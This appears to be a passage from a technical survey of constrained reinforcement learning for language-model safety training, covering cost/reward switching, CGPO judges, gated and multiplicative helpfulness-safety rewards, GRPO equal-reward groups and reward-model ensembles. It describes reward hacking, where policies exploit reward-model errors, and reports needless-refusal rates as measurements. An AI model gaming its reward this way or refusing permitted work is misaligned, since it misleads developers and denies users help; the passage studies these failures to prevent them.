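For example, suppose a model has one parameter $x$, a reward of $2x$ and a cost of $x$. The cost limit is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, so training takes a cost step whenever $x$ exceeds 1.1 and a reward step otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward step adds 0.2 to $x$ and a cost step subtracts 0.1.

| Update | $x$ with a hard switch | $x$ with a soft switch, $\beta = 5$ |
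|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.025 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.038 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 1.031 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 1.034 |

The hard switch repeats a cycle of one reward step and two cost steps. The cost gradient is missing for only one update at a time, so the switch doesn't create a lasting blind region. But $x$ is above even the tolerated limit at two of the three points in the cycle, so a developer who stopped at an arbitrary update would probably keep a model that exceeds it. A smaller learning rate reduces the swings in $x$.

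The cycle also has the same effect as a multiplier. A constant multiplier of 2 would balance the two gradients here, because $2x - 2x$ has zero slope, and it would give the cost two thirds of the weight. Switching gives the cost the same share by using two thirds of the updates to reduce it. Upadhyay and colleagues informally describe switching as a random approximation to a weighted average of the two gradients.

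They also propose a soft gate, which mixes the gradients near the limit. If $g$ is the cost minus its limit, the cost gradient gets the weight

$$w = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1 + \beta(g - \epsilon))\big)$$

and the reward gradient gets $1 - w$. This "trimmed hinge" is 1 when $g$ is above the tolerance, falls in a straight line below it, and reaches zero at a distance of $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, the example starts to weigh the cost at $x = 0.9$ and settles at about 1.033, where $w$ is two thirds.

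Their guarantee assumes convex functions whose slopes never exceed $G$, exact gradients and a starting point at distance $D$ from the solution. It sets

$$\epsilon = \frac{2DG}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{\epsilon}, \qquad \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weighted average of the points visited below the tolerated limit is then within $\epsilon$ of the best objective value and breaks the constraint by at most $\epsilon$. The corresponding theorem for hard switching gives $\epsilon = DG/\sqrt{T}$, so the soft version needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect faster training from soft switching.

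Their experiments do, although they used only small random quadratic problems with ten variables. Soft switching converged faster and more smoothly, partly because hard switching needed smaller steps to avoid large oscillations. These runs used $\beta = 1$, which is much gentler than the theorem's value. In the example, the theorem's formula gives $\beta = 20$, which at a learning rate of 0.1 produces exactly the same cycle as the hard switch. To settle, it would need a smaller step, such as the theorem's 0.0125. With $\beta = 1$, $x$ settles at about 0.77, which gives up nearly a quarter of the permitted reward for an extra safety margin that may be worth having.

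### Rare harm and small batches

The toy example assumes that the switch uses the true cost. The main theorem in *CRPO* makes the same assumption, because its cost estimate sums over every state and action and so cannot miss a rare one. The neural-network version estimates the cost from a sampled batch, and Xu and colleagues note that this estimate is accurate only if the batch is large.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses and the limit is once in 2,000. A batch of 256 responses contains no harmful answer with probability $0.999^{256}$, or about 77%. The switch therefore selects a reward step for most batches, even though the true rate is twice the limit. In the remaining 23%, the estimated rate is at least 1/256, or 0.39%, which is nearly eight times the limit, and the switch selects a cost step.

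A multiplier wouldn't help much in the batches without harm, where every response has the same cost. The damage comes from the proportion of reward steps to cost steps. Suppose, as in the one-dimensional example, that the two balance only when two thirds of updates are cost steps. With no tolerance, the harm rate would then rise to about 0.43%, where two thirds of batches contain a harmful answer. This rate depends on the batch size and is more than eight times the limit of 0.05%.

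Larger samples largely fix this. If the true rate were 0.1%, a check on 20,000 responses would find 10 or fewer harmful ones only about 1% of the time. The balance in the same calculation would move to about 0.06%, close to the intended limit. But 20,000 responses is 78 batches, so checking this many before every update would take a lot of compute.

A tolerance makes rare harm harder to detect. If the switch allows a harm rate of up to 1%, it triggers a safety step only when a batch of 256 answers contains at least three harmful ones. At a true rate of 0.1%, that happens about once in 430 batches. The other batches get reward steps, which make harmful answers more likely when they look more helpful than a refusal. Kliachkin and colleagues shrink the tolerance during training. Their printed schedule starts at 0.1 and falls below 0.0001 by the tenth update, so the switch soon responds to any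 violation in the sample.

A running average estimates the rate of harmful responses more precisely by reusing old batches, but it responds late to changes. If it keeps 90% of its previous value after each batch of 256, it is about as precise as a single check on 4,900 responses. But when the true rate jumps from zero to 0.1%, the average takes about seven batches to pass the limit of 0.05%. It also stays above the limit for several batches after the harmful responses stop, so training continues to take safety steps, most of which have nothing harmful to correct.

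Choosing the prompts probably takes less compute. In their fairness experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues drew equal numbers of people from every group at each step, so they could always compute every constraint. A safety team could reserve part of each batch for adversarial prompts and give that part a separate limit. If the model answers 5% of those prompts harmfully, a set of 256 will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer.

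### Constraint-Rectified Training

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CRPO's switch to shorten a language model's reasoning (the objective) without making it less accurate (the constraint). The results show how switching works in a language model when the constraint is easy to measure, though they don't concern safety.

For each batch, a frozen copy of the original model answers the same problems. If the trained model's accuracy is lower than the copy's by more than a small tolerance, the update raises accuracy. Otherwise it shortens the responses. This avoids choosing an absolute accuracy target in advance. Once the responses stop getting shorter, a second stage maximises accuracy while keeping the length close to what the first stage achieved.

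The team trained on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, with batches of 128 problems and 16 responses to each. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they also tested the first stage alone and a multiplier method:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar tests (%) | Tokens | Accuracy, other tests (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 3,428 | 50.8 | 9,895 |
| Multiplier | 82.3 | 2,461 | 50.1 | 8,607 |
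| Switching, first stage only | 84.5 | 2,550 | 52.0 | 8,613 |
| Switching, both stages | 85.4 | 2,499 | 52.4 | 8,786 |

The fairest comparison is between the multiplier and the first stage alone. Switching was about two points more accurate at nearly the same length, which is decent evidence for switching, though from a single model. With Qwen3-4B, the two-stage method cut the average length by 45%, but accuracy fell from 65.8% to 63.0%, so the constraint did not fully protect accuracy on the tests.

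The smaller model also became less accurate on some problems even though its average accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 84.4% to 84.6%. Among the problems whose responses became shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%. Some of this is sampling noise, since each problem had only 16 responses. If the constraint had been on harm, the same pattern could have meant that responses to a fifth of prompts became more harmful while the average stayed within its limit.

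Switching can enforce a constraint on accuracy much more easily than one on rare harm. At 80% accuracy, the standard error from 2,048 independent responses is about 0.9 percentage points. The error is larger when responses to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, but comparing both models on the same problems removes some of this noise. The success of Constraint-Rectified Training is therefore weak evidence that switching can control a harm that appears once in 1,000 responses.

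### CGPO: a gate for every response

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a related method that Tengyu Xu worked on at Meta after writing *CRPO* as first author. Like CRPO, CGPO has no multiplier. It uses judges to check every response, whereas CRPO compares a batch average with a limit, so CGPO can penalise one harmful answer among 1,000 as soon as it is sampled.

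Some judges are simple programs, which check a mathematical answer or run code. Others are language models that look for factual errors, needless refusals or unsafe content. A response fails if any judge that applies to it finds a violation. CGPO then updates the model with one of three optimisers, which differ most when every sampled response to a prompt fails:

| Optimiser | Usual update | When every response to a prompt fails |
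|---|---|---|
| CRPG | Policy gradient, with zero reward for failures | Lowers the failures if other prompts earned a reward |
| CODPO | DPO on the best passing and worst failing response | Skips the prompt |
| CRRAFT | Imitates the best passing response | Imitates a stored answer if it passes, otherwise skips the prompt |

CRPG subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, whereas GRPO subtracts each prompt's average. Suppose a model refuses one harmful request four times, earning 0.6 each time, and complies with a second harmful request four times, earning zero. The batch average is 0.3, so every harmful answer gets an advantage of $-0.3$. GRPO would compare the four harmful answers only with each other, so their advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. CODPO has the same weakness on the prompts where the model is worst, and CRRAFT avoids it only if developers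 have supplied a safe answer.

CRPG has another gate that could work against safety. It multiplies the reward of each response $y$ by

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ limits the distance from the reference model. This should discourage the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. But suppose the reference model gives a particular refusal a probability of 0.1% and $K$ is 5. Once training has raised that refusal to 15%, its reward is zero, the same as for a harmful answer. A looser limit on harmful prompts would reduce this problem, and CGPO does let developers set $K$ separately for each task.

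Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on five tasks at once, including general chat, mathematics and programming, and resisting harmful requests. Each task had its own judges and settings, and harmful requests had a reward model trained for safety, so a dangerous answer couldn't earn reward merely for being useful. All the CGPO and PPO runs started from the same model, which had already had a short period of DPO training, and lasted 600 updates. These are the safety results:

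| Training | Safety violations (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3 | 16 |
| Longer DPO | 2 | 17 |
| PPO | 3 | 12 |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5 | 4 |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2 | 12 |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1 | 24 |

CRPG did best on mathematics and programming but had the most safety violations, so the paper's statement that it beat PPO and DPO on all benchmarks is wrong for the safety benchmark. A likely reason for the violations is that one judge penalises needless refusals in general chat, which may also have made the model less willing to refuse harmful requests. CODPO had the fewest violations but the most needless refusals. CRRAFT was slightly safer than PPO with the same rate of needless refusals, but the safety difference was one percentage point in rounded figures, which is weak evidence.

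The judges had a much clearer effect on programming. With PPO, which had no judges, accuracy on a basic programming test without worked examples fell to 0.2%, compared with 63% for CRPG. When the team removed the judges from CRPG, its programming scores also dropped sharply after about 180 updates. The team didn't report what happened to safety in that run, so the safety judge's contribution is unknown. A classifier similar to that judge counted the violations, and it may have missed some of the same harmful answers as the judge.

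## Rewards that pay for help only when the answer is safe

CGPO gives no reward to a response that any of its judges rejects. Meta and OpenAI have trained widely used chat models with related rewards, in which helpfulness counts fully only if the response is safe. Such rewards stop a model from earning credit for useful but dangerous answers. They can also give all those answers the same reward, and with GRPO the model may then learn nothing from the prompts where it behaves worst.

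### Llama 2's switch between two scores

For the chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of safety. Their scores, $R_h$ and $R_s$, lie between 0 and 1. Meta also tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses. During PPO, each response to a prompt $x$ received the score

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

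Meta then put this score on an unbounded scale, normalised it and subtracted a KL penalty.

The rule never combines the two scores. Helpfulness has no effect on the reward for a tagged prompt, so a curt refusal can receive as high a reward as a careful and useful one. For an untagged prompt, the safety score matters only if it falls below the threshold, so a score of 0.16 has the same effect as 0.99.

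On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If untagged prompts were similar, training would reward the other 45% purely for being helpful. Training therefore had to rely mostly on the tags to catch unsafe responses, and it could miss harmful answers to prompts that nobody had marked as risky.

The switch can also lower the reward for a very unhelpful response when its safety score rises. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.16, its reward falls to 0.05. This probably did little damage, since it only affects responses that are almost useless.

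The safety score is graded, so where it determines the reward, two unsafe responses with scores of 0.02 and 0.12 earn different rewards. Training can therefore favour the less harmful one even if the model never gives a safe answer. The safety model had some basis for such distinctions, because both responses were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons that Meta's annotators made for safety.

### Safe-completions: helpfulness times safety

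OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to how harmful a request looked, so a small change in wording could change the response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise. The model refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously.

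Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the request. A supervised stage first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a value in between for borderline or minor ones. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asks, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting useful alternatives.

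The table applies both companies' rules to the same three invented responses:

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Llama 2, tagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with some harmful detail | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Only the product ranks the general guidance first, which is what OpenAI wanted for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. But it also ranks the partly harmful answer above the curt refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly obeying the safety policy, but the product is strict only when $s$ is zero. Otherwise, a gain in one score can offset a loss in the other. If the safety score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the reward still rises as long as helpfulness grows by more than a third.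 Counting alternatives as help reduces the problem, since a refusal with $h = 0.5$ would score 0.50, well above the partly harmful answer.

OpenAI tested the approach in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. For each of 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour, three to five outside reviewers saw a pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which:

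| Model | Safety training | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to o4-mini | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Similar to o4-mini | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

Results were similar when an automated grader scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled experiment, safe-completions made the model safer on prompts with unclear intent and left its safety about the same on openly malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit acts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on the unclear prompts and by 10 on the malicious ones.

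The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A graded safety score could well have this effect, because it rewards a minor violation more than a severe one.

This is good evidence for the whole approach but weaker evidence for the product reward itself. The controlled experiment replaced both the supervised examples and the reward, so either could have caused the improvement. Some of the gain in helpfulness also comes from how OpenAI measured it. On malicious prompts, the automated helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, where every flat refusal gets a 1. A model that learned to add a few safer suggestions to its refusals would gain a point or two without any other change.

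### When multiplying is the same as gating

If a safety judge can return only 0 or 1, the product equals the helpfulness score for a safe response and zero for an unsafe one. It is then an ordinary gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove this for rewards that discourage long answers. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $P$ be a penalty that grows more negative with length. A gated reward applies the penalty only to correct answers, while a multiplicative reward scales $R$ by a factor $S$:

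$$R + \lambda P \cdot \mathbf{1}\{R = 1\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \cdot S, \quad \text{with } S = 1 + \lambda P$$

Both rewards are 0 for a wrong answer and $1 + \lambda P$ for a correct one, so training is the same with either.

With graded scores they differ. The same paper works out how a product behaves when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In terms of helpfulness and safety, with bars for group averages, the result is

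$$hs - \overline{hs} = s\,(h - \bar h) + \bar h\,(s - \bar s) - \text{Cov}(h, s)$$

In the first term, a difference in helpfulness counts in proportion to the response's safety, so it does not count at all when $s = 0$. In a sum such as $h + \lambda s$, it always has its full weight.

Li and colleagues found that the product worked better in practice when rewards were graded. They trained Qwen3-8B for general chat with a learned reward model. Training with the product raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark judged by another model, from 77.2 to 92.8 and barely changed the length of its answers. Plain GRPO reached 90.6 but doubled answer length. When they replaced the product with a penalty that switched on above a fixed reward, every threshold they tried gave a lower reward than plain GRPO and made answers too short.

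They attribute the problem to the jump in the reward at the threshold. That explanation is doubtful, because the penalty strength listed for their chat runs removes only about 0.001 from a reward between 0 and 1 at average length. If the threshold runs used the same strength, the jump was about that small. The experiment is a reason to be careful with hard thresholds, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong with them.

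### Paying for the easy goal only after the hard one

A conditional reward gives credit for one goal only if the response also meets another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used one in *GDPO* to stop a model from improving on an easy goal at the expense of a hard one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, so the model quickly learned to keep its responses short, but its accuracy fell. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

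They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The condition raised accuracy with both algorithms, and the GDPO model ended up more accurate than the original model while writing far fewer long responses. But wrong answers no longer received any reward for being short, and many more responses exceeded the length limit than without the condition. Similarly, a reward that counts helpfulness only when the answer is safe does not encourage unsafe answers to be more helpful, which is desirable in safety training.

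GDPO itself changes how GRPO combines several rewards. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. Suppose a group contains two responses, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so a response that earns both gets twice the advantage of a response that earns one.

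Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't help when two equally weighted rewards are exactly opposed. Suppose three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, say that GDPO's would not be, but they are zero too, because each reward is 1 minus the other and the normalised values cancel. The rewards are opposed in the same way when every answer in a group is either helpful and unsafe or safe and useless, so with equal weights neither algorithm would favour the safe answers.

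### A veto that pays nothing for good behaviour

Another option is to let a detector take reward away without ever adding any. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, did this in October 2026 for models that generate images. Their main reward came from a model of human preferences, and training had found two ways to exploit it. Images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, and some drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. The team built a detector for each exploit and adjusted the normalised preference score $z$ as follows:

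$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit that matters for the prompt, and 0 otherwise. A flagged image loses any preference score above the average. There is no bonus for an unflagged image, so the model can't earn reward just by avoiding flags.

An alternative to the veto is to add a reward for passing the detectors. With the team's own preference model, training with this extra reward produced images that beat the original model's in 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With a public preference model, the figures were 41.9% for the extra reward and 57.1% for the veto.

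However, training without any detector did slightly better, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The veto avoided the damage that the added reward did, but it didn't improve the overall result. It may have reduced the exploits, since clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model trained with the veto, compared with 3% for the model trained without detectors. Ban and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

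This form of veto would be too weak for harmful requests, because it lowers a flagged response only to the average score of zero. Suppose a harmful answer has a preference score of $+1.5$ and a curt refusal has $-0.8$. After the veto, the harmful answer scores 0 and still beats the refusal, unless some other reward favours the refusal. Multiplying scores that run from 0 to 1 avoids this problem, because zero is then the lowest possible reward.

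### When all eight answers are unsafe

Suppose a developer uses the product as the reward in GRPO. The model gives eight answers to a harmful request, all severe violations with $s = 0$. Their helpfulness scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, with two answers at each value.

| Helpfulness | Reward $hs$ | Advantage | Reward $h + \lambda s$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
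| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.34 |

The product makes every advantage zero, so the reward has no effect on the model, while the sum makes the most helpful of the harmful answers more likely. Raising the weight on safety doesn't fix this. All eight answers have the same safety score, so $\lambda s$ adds the same amount to each and cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. The product is clearly the better of the two, because the sum trains the model to be more useful to an attacker.

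If helpfulness and safety are separate rewards, GDPO has the same problem as summing them. When all the sampled answers are equally unsafe, the safety advantages are zero but the helpfulness advantages are not, so training still favors the more helpful unsafe answers. Giving the helpfulness reward only to safe answers makes the helpfulness advantages zero too.

With the product, however, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all eight answers are severe violations. It keeps learning from prompts it already answers safely all eight times, because the helpfulness scores of those answers still differ.

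If one safe answer earns any reward above zero while the other seven answers earn nothing, its advantage is $+2.65$ and theirs are $-0.38$. These numbers are the same for a helpfulness score of 0.1 as for 0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But if the safe answer is a refusal with a helpfulness score of exactly zero, all eight rewards are zero and the refusal goes unrewarded. Multiplying helpfulness by safety can therefore teach a model to refuse only if refusals get some credit for helpfulness. OpenAI provides this credit by counting a good refusal as helpful.

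A curt refusal can also get a negative advantage when another safe answer is better. With one refusal at 0.1, one useful and safe answer at 0.8 and six harmful answers at zero, the advantages are $-0.05$ for the refusal, $+2.63$ for the useful answer and $-0.43$ for each harmful answer. This seems acceptable, since the harmful answers' advantage is much more negative than the refusal's.

Bay and Yearick's formula for equal-reward groups also gives the share of groups that contain both safe and unsafe answers:

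| Harm rate | Groups of eight with both kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

At a harm rate of 99%, the model needs about 13 groups of eight answers on average to get one that contains a safe answer. Larger groups help mostly because they increase the total number of answers sampled. A group of 64 contains a safe answer 47% of the time, but eight groups of eight, which also total 64 answers, are just as likely to include one.

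PPO's learned baseline helps only temporarily. If its second network predicts a reward above zero for the prompt, eight answers that all score zero get negative advantages, and training makes them all less likely. Once the network has learned to predict zero, the advantages disappear under PPO too.

A graded safety score does better if it separates mild violations from severe ones. A mild violation with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 0.3$ gets a reward of 0.18, while a severe one with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.05$ gets 0.045, so GRPO would favour the milder one even in a group with no safe answers. Supervised training before reinforcement learning also helps. OpenAI's first stage teaches the model to produce safe answers, which makes groups with no safe answers less likely later.

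### A safety run that learned nothing

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (November 2026) give the clearest report of GRPO failing in this setting. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, they tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer without weakening its mathematics. For harmful requests, their graded reward rose as the answer and the visible reasoning gave less harmful help, and for harmless requests it rose with helpfulness.

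The team foresaw that many difficult prompts might always produce unsafe answers. During training they therefore added a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, and they removed it for testing. They first ran GRPO on 30 prompts with eight responses to each and saw no learning, so they tried larger sets. These are the shares of unsafe responses afterwards, compared with 15.4% for the original model:

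| Training prompts | Unsafe responses (%) | Change from the original model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.3 | +5.9 |
| 50 | 23.7 | +8.3 |
| 100 | 19.5 | +4.1 |
| 500 | 17.4 | +2.0 |
| 800 | 16.6 | +1.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.2 | −0.2 |

Latif and colleagues suggest that groups with equal rewards were responsible, mainly those that had already succeeded. With the safety instructions in place, a harmful request could easily produce eight clean refusals, and a harmless one eight equally good answers. Each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times, so most may have stopped contributing early on. But the team didn't report how many groups had equal rewards, so this is a guess.

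This explanation is also incomplete. A missing gradient would leave the model where it started, and the KL penalty would pull it back there, yet the runs with 30 and 50 prompts ended well above 15.4%. The few prompts that still had unequal rewards may have pushed the model in an unhelpful direction, which is consistent with the paper's account. The settings of these exploratory runs may also have differed in ways the team didn't document. Even the run with 1,000 prompts showed no clear improvement: it differed from the original model by $-0.2$ percentage points, with a 95% interval from $-1.9$ to $+1.6$.

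Their own method did work with 30 prompts, lowering the share of unsafe responses to 9.9%. At each step, it makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, compares their average rewards on ten prompts each, and moves the model towards the better copies. An added term keeps the weights near their starting values. Because the method compares copies of the model, it doesn't need different rewards within one prompt's group. That can't fully explain its success, because without the added term the share was 13.8%, which was not clearly better than no training. The successful method also generated 90,000 responses, compared with 19,200 for GRPO.

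The experiment is therefore weak evidence about groups in which every answer is unsafe, but it shows how a fix for them can overshoot. If safety instructions raise the share of safe answers on a prompt from 1% to 50%, nearly all groups become informative, but at 99% only 7.7% of groups are informative, the same as at 1%.

Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions about driving scenes. They generated a group of eight responses per question and logged the share of groups in which every response got the same reward. That share had reached 100% by the end of training. Test accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.4%, but the number of correct answers on hazard prediction fell from 542 to 530 out of 659.

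They argue that training lost its learning signal because groups were either all correct on easy scenes or all wrong on hard ones. The first case seems to have dominated at the end, since the average reward in their log had reached 2.75, the highest possible, so the logged batch contained no wrong answers. A developer who sees a high share of equal-reward groups needs to know which kind they are, because that statistic counts all-safe and all-harmful groups alike.

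### Dropping equal groups or learning from them

DAPO discards groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, since their rewards are equal, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative. The GDPO experiments and those of Li and colleagues used similar filters.

Filtering is useful for safety but doesn't reach the worst prompts. Suppose a model answers half the prompts harmfully 50% of the time and the other half 99% of the time. About 93% of the groups that survive the filter come from the first half. This imbalance existed before filtering, since the discarded groups had no gradient from the reward anyway. The extra sampling even gives the difficult prompts a few more chances. But when a batch is full of informative groups, developers may not notice that some prompts never contribute. They could easily keep a list of the prompts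 whose groups were all unsafe, and use it to see where their training has no effect.

RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts) uses groups of responses that all received the same reward, instead of dropping them. It makes every response in an all-correct group more likely and every response in an all-wrong group less likely, with a strength that varies by token according to how uncertain the model was. It was designed for mathematics, but in safety training it would make harmful answers less likely even when all eight answers in a group were harmful. It would have to use the safety score to decide which groups had failed. If it used only the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, eight flat refusals could also all receive zero, and the method would then make refusals less likely.

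The correction may be weaker than it sounds. The earlier single-parameter policy either refuses or complies. If it refuses 1% of the time and every answer in an all-harmful group gets an advantage of $-1$, these groups add about 0.009 to the expected gradient towards refusing. Groups that contain a refusal add about 0.026 under ordinary GRPO, although they make up only 8% of the total. They add more because rewarding a rare refusal changes the odds a lot, while penalising an answer that the model is almost certain to give barely changes them. Both contributions shrink in proportion to the refusal rate.

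A language model also has many ways to word a harmful answer. Lowering the probability of eight of them may mostly raise the probability of the others, because none of the eight is an example of a good answer. If the model begins almost every answer with the same harmful tokens, penalizing those tokens strongly is the kind of update that Qi and colleagues found could make training collapse.

Supplying a safe answer looks more promising for prompts whose groups always fail. Developers can add a stored refusal to the supervised data when every sampled response fails, as CGPO's CRRAFT optimiser does. Like Latif and colleagues, they can also add safety instructions during sampling only for the prompts that need them, then remove the instructions once safe answers appear often enough without them.

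## Taking the lowest of several scores

A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety depends on the reward models that produce the two scores. Every reward model makes errors, and a policy in training tends to find the responses that the model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. One defence is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and give each response the lowest score that any of them assigns. The policy can then exploit the reward only by finding a response that every model overrates.

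### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this rule, worst-case optimisation, with two others. For $k$ reward models with scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the three rewards are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \mu - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \mu)^2$$

The last one, uncertainty weighting, subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from five models, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

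| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, scored accurately | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Good answer that one model underrates | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

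The mean ranks the second answer above the first because of a single faulty score. The minimum avoids that mistake but ranks the third answer last because of one mistakenly low score. All three rules rank the fourth answer highest.

The minimum is a fairly benign gate. It discards four of the five scores for each response but always keeps the lowest, so high scores from the other models can't mask a low score from one. Training also raises this minimum, so a score that doesn't improve with the others tends to become the lowest and get corrected.

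Taking the lowest score works only if the models score on the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that preference pairs determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to a prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one of five models has a constant 3 points lower than the others', it will supply nearly every minimum and the other four will have almost no influence. They prevent this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

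Coste and colleagues tested the rules in an artificial setting where the true reward is known. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of responses. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five models differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

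They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean eventually led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. In PPO training, the minimum and uncertainty weighting reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it required a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the true reward.

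A later analysis connects the three rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the reward

$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This is a soft gate. It approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero and the mean as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 1$, it scores the second answer in the table at 1.22 and the third at 1.68, so unlike the hard minimum, it ranks the good answer above the bad one.

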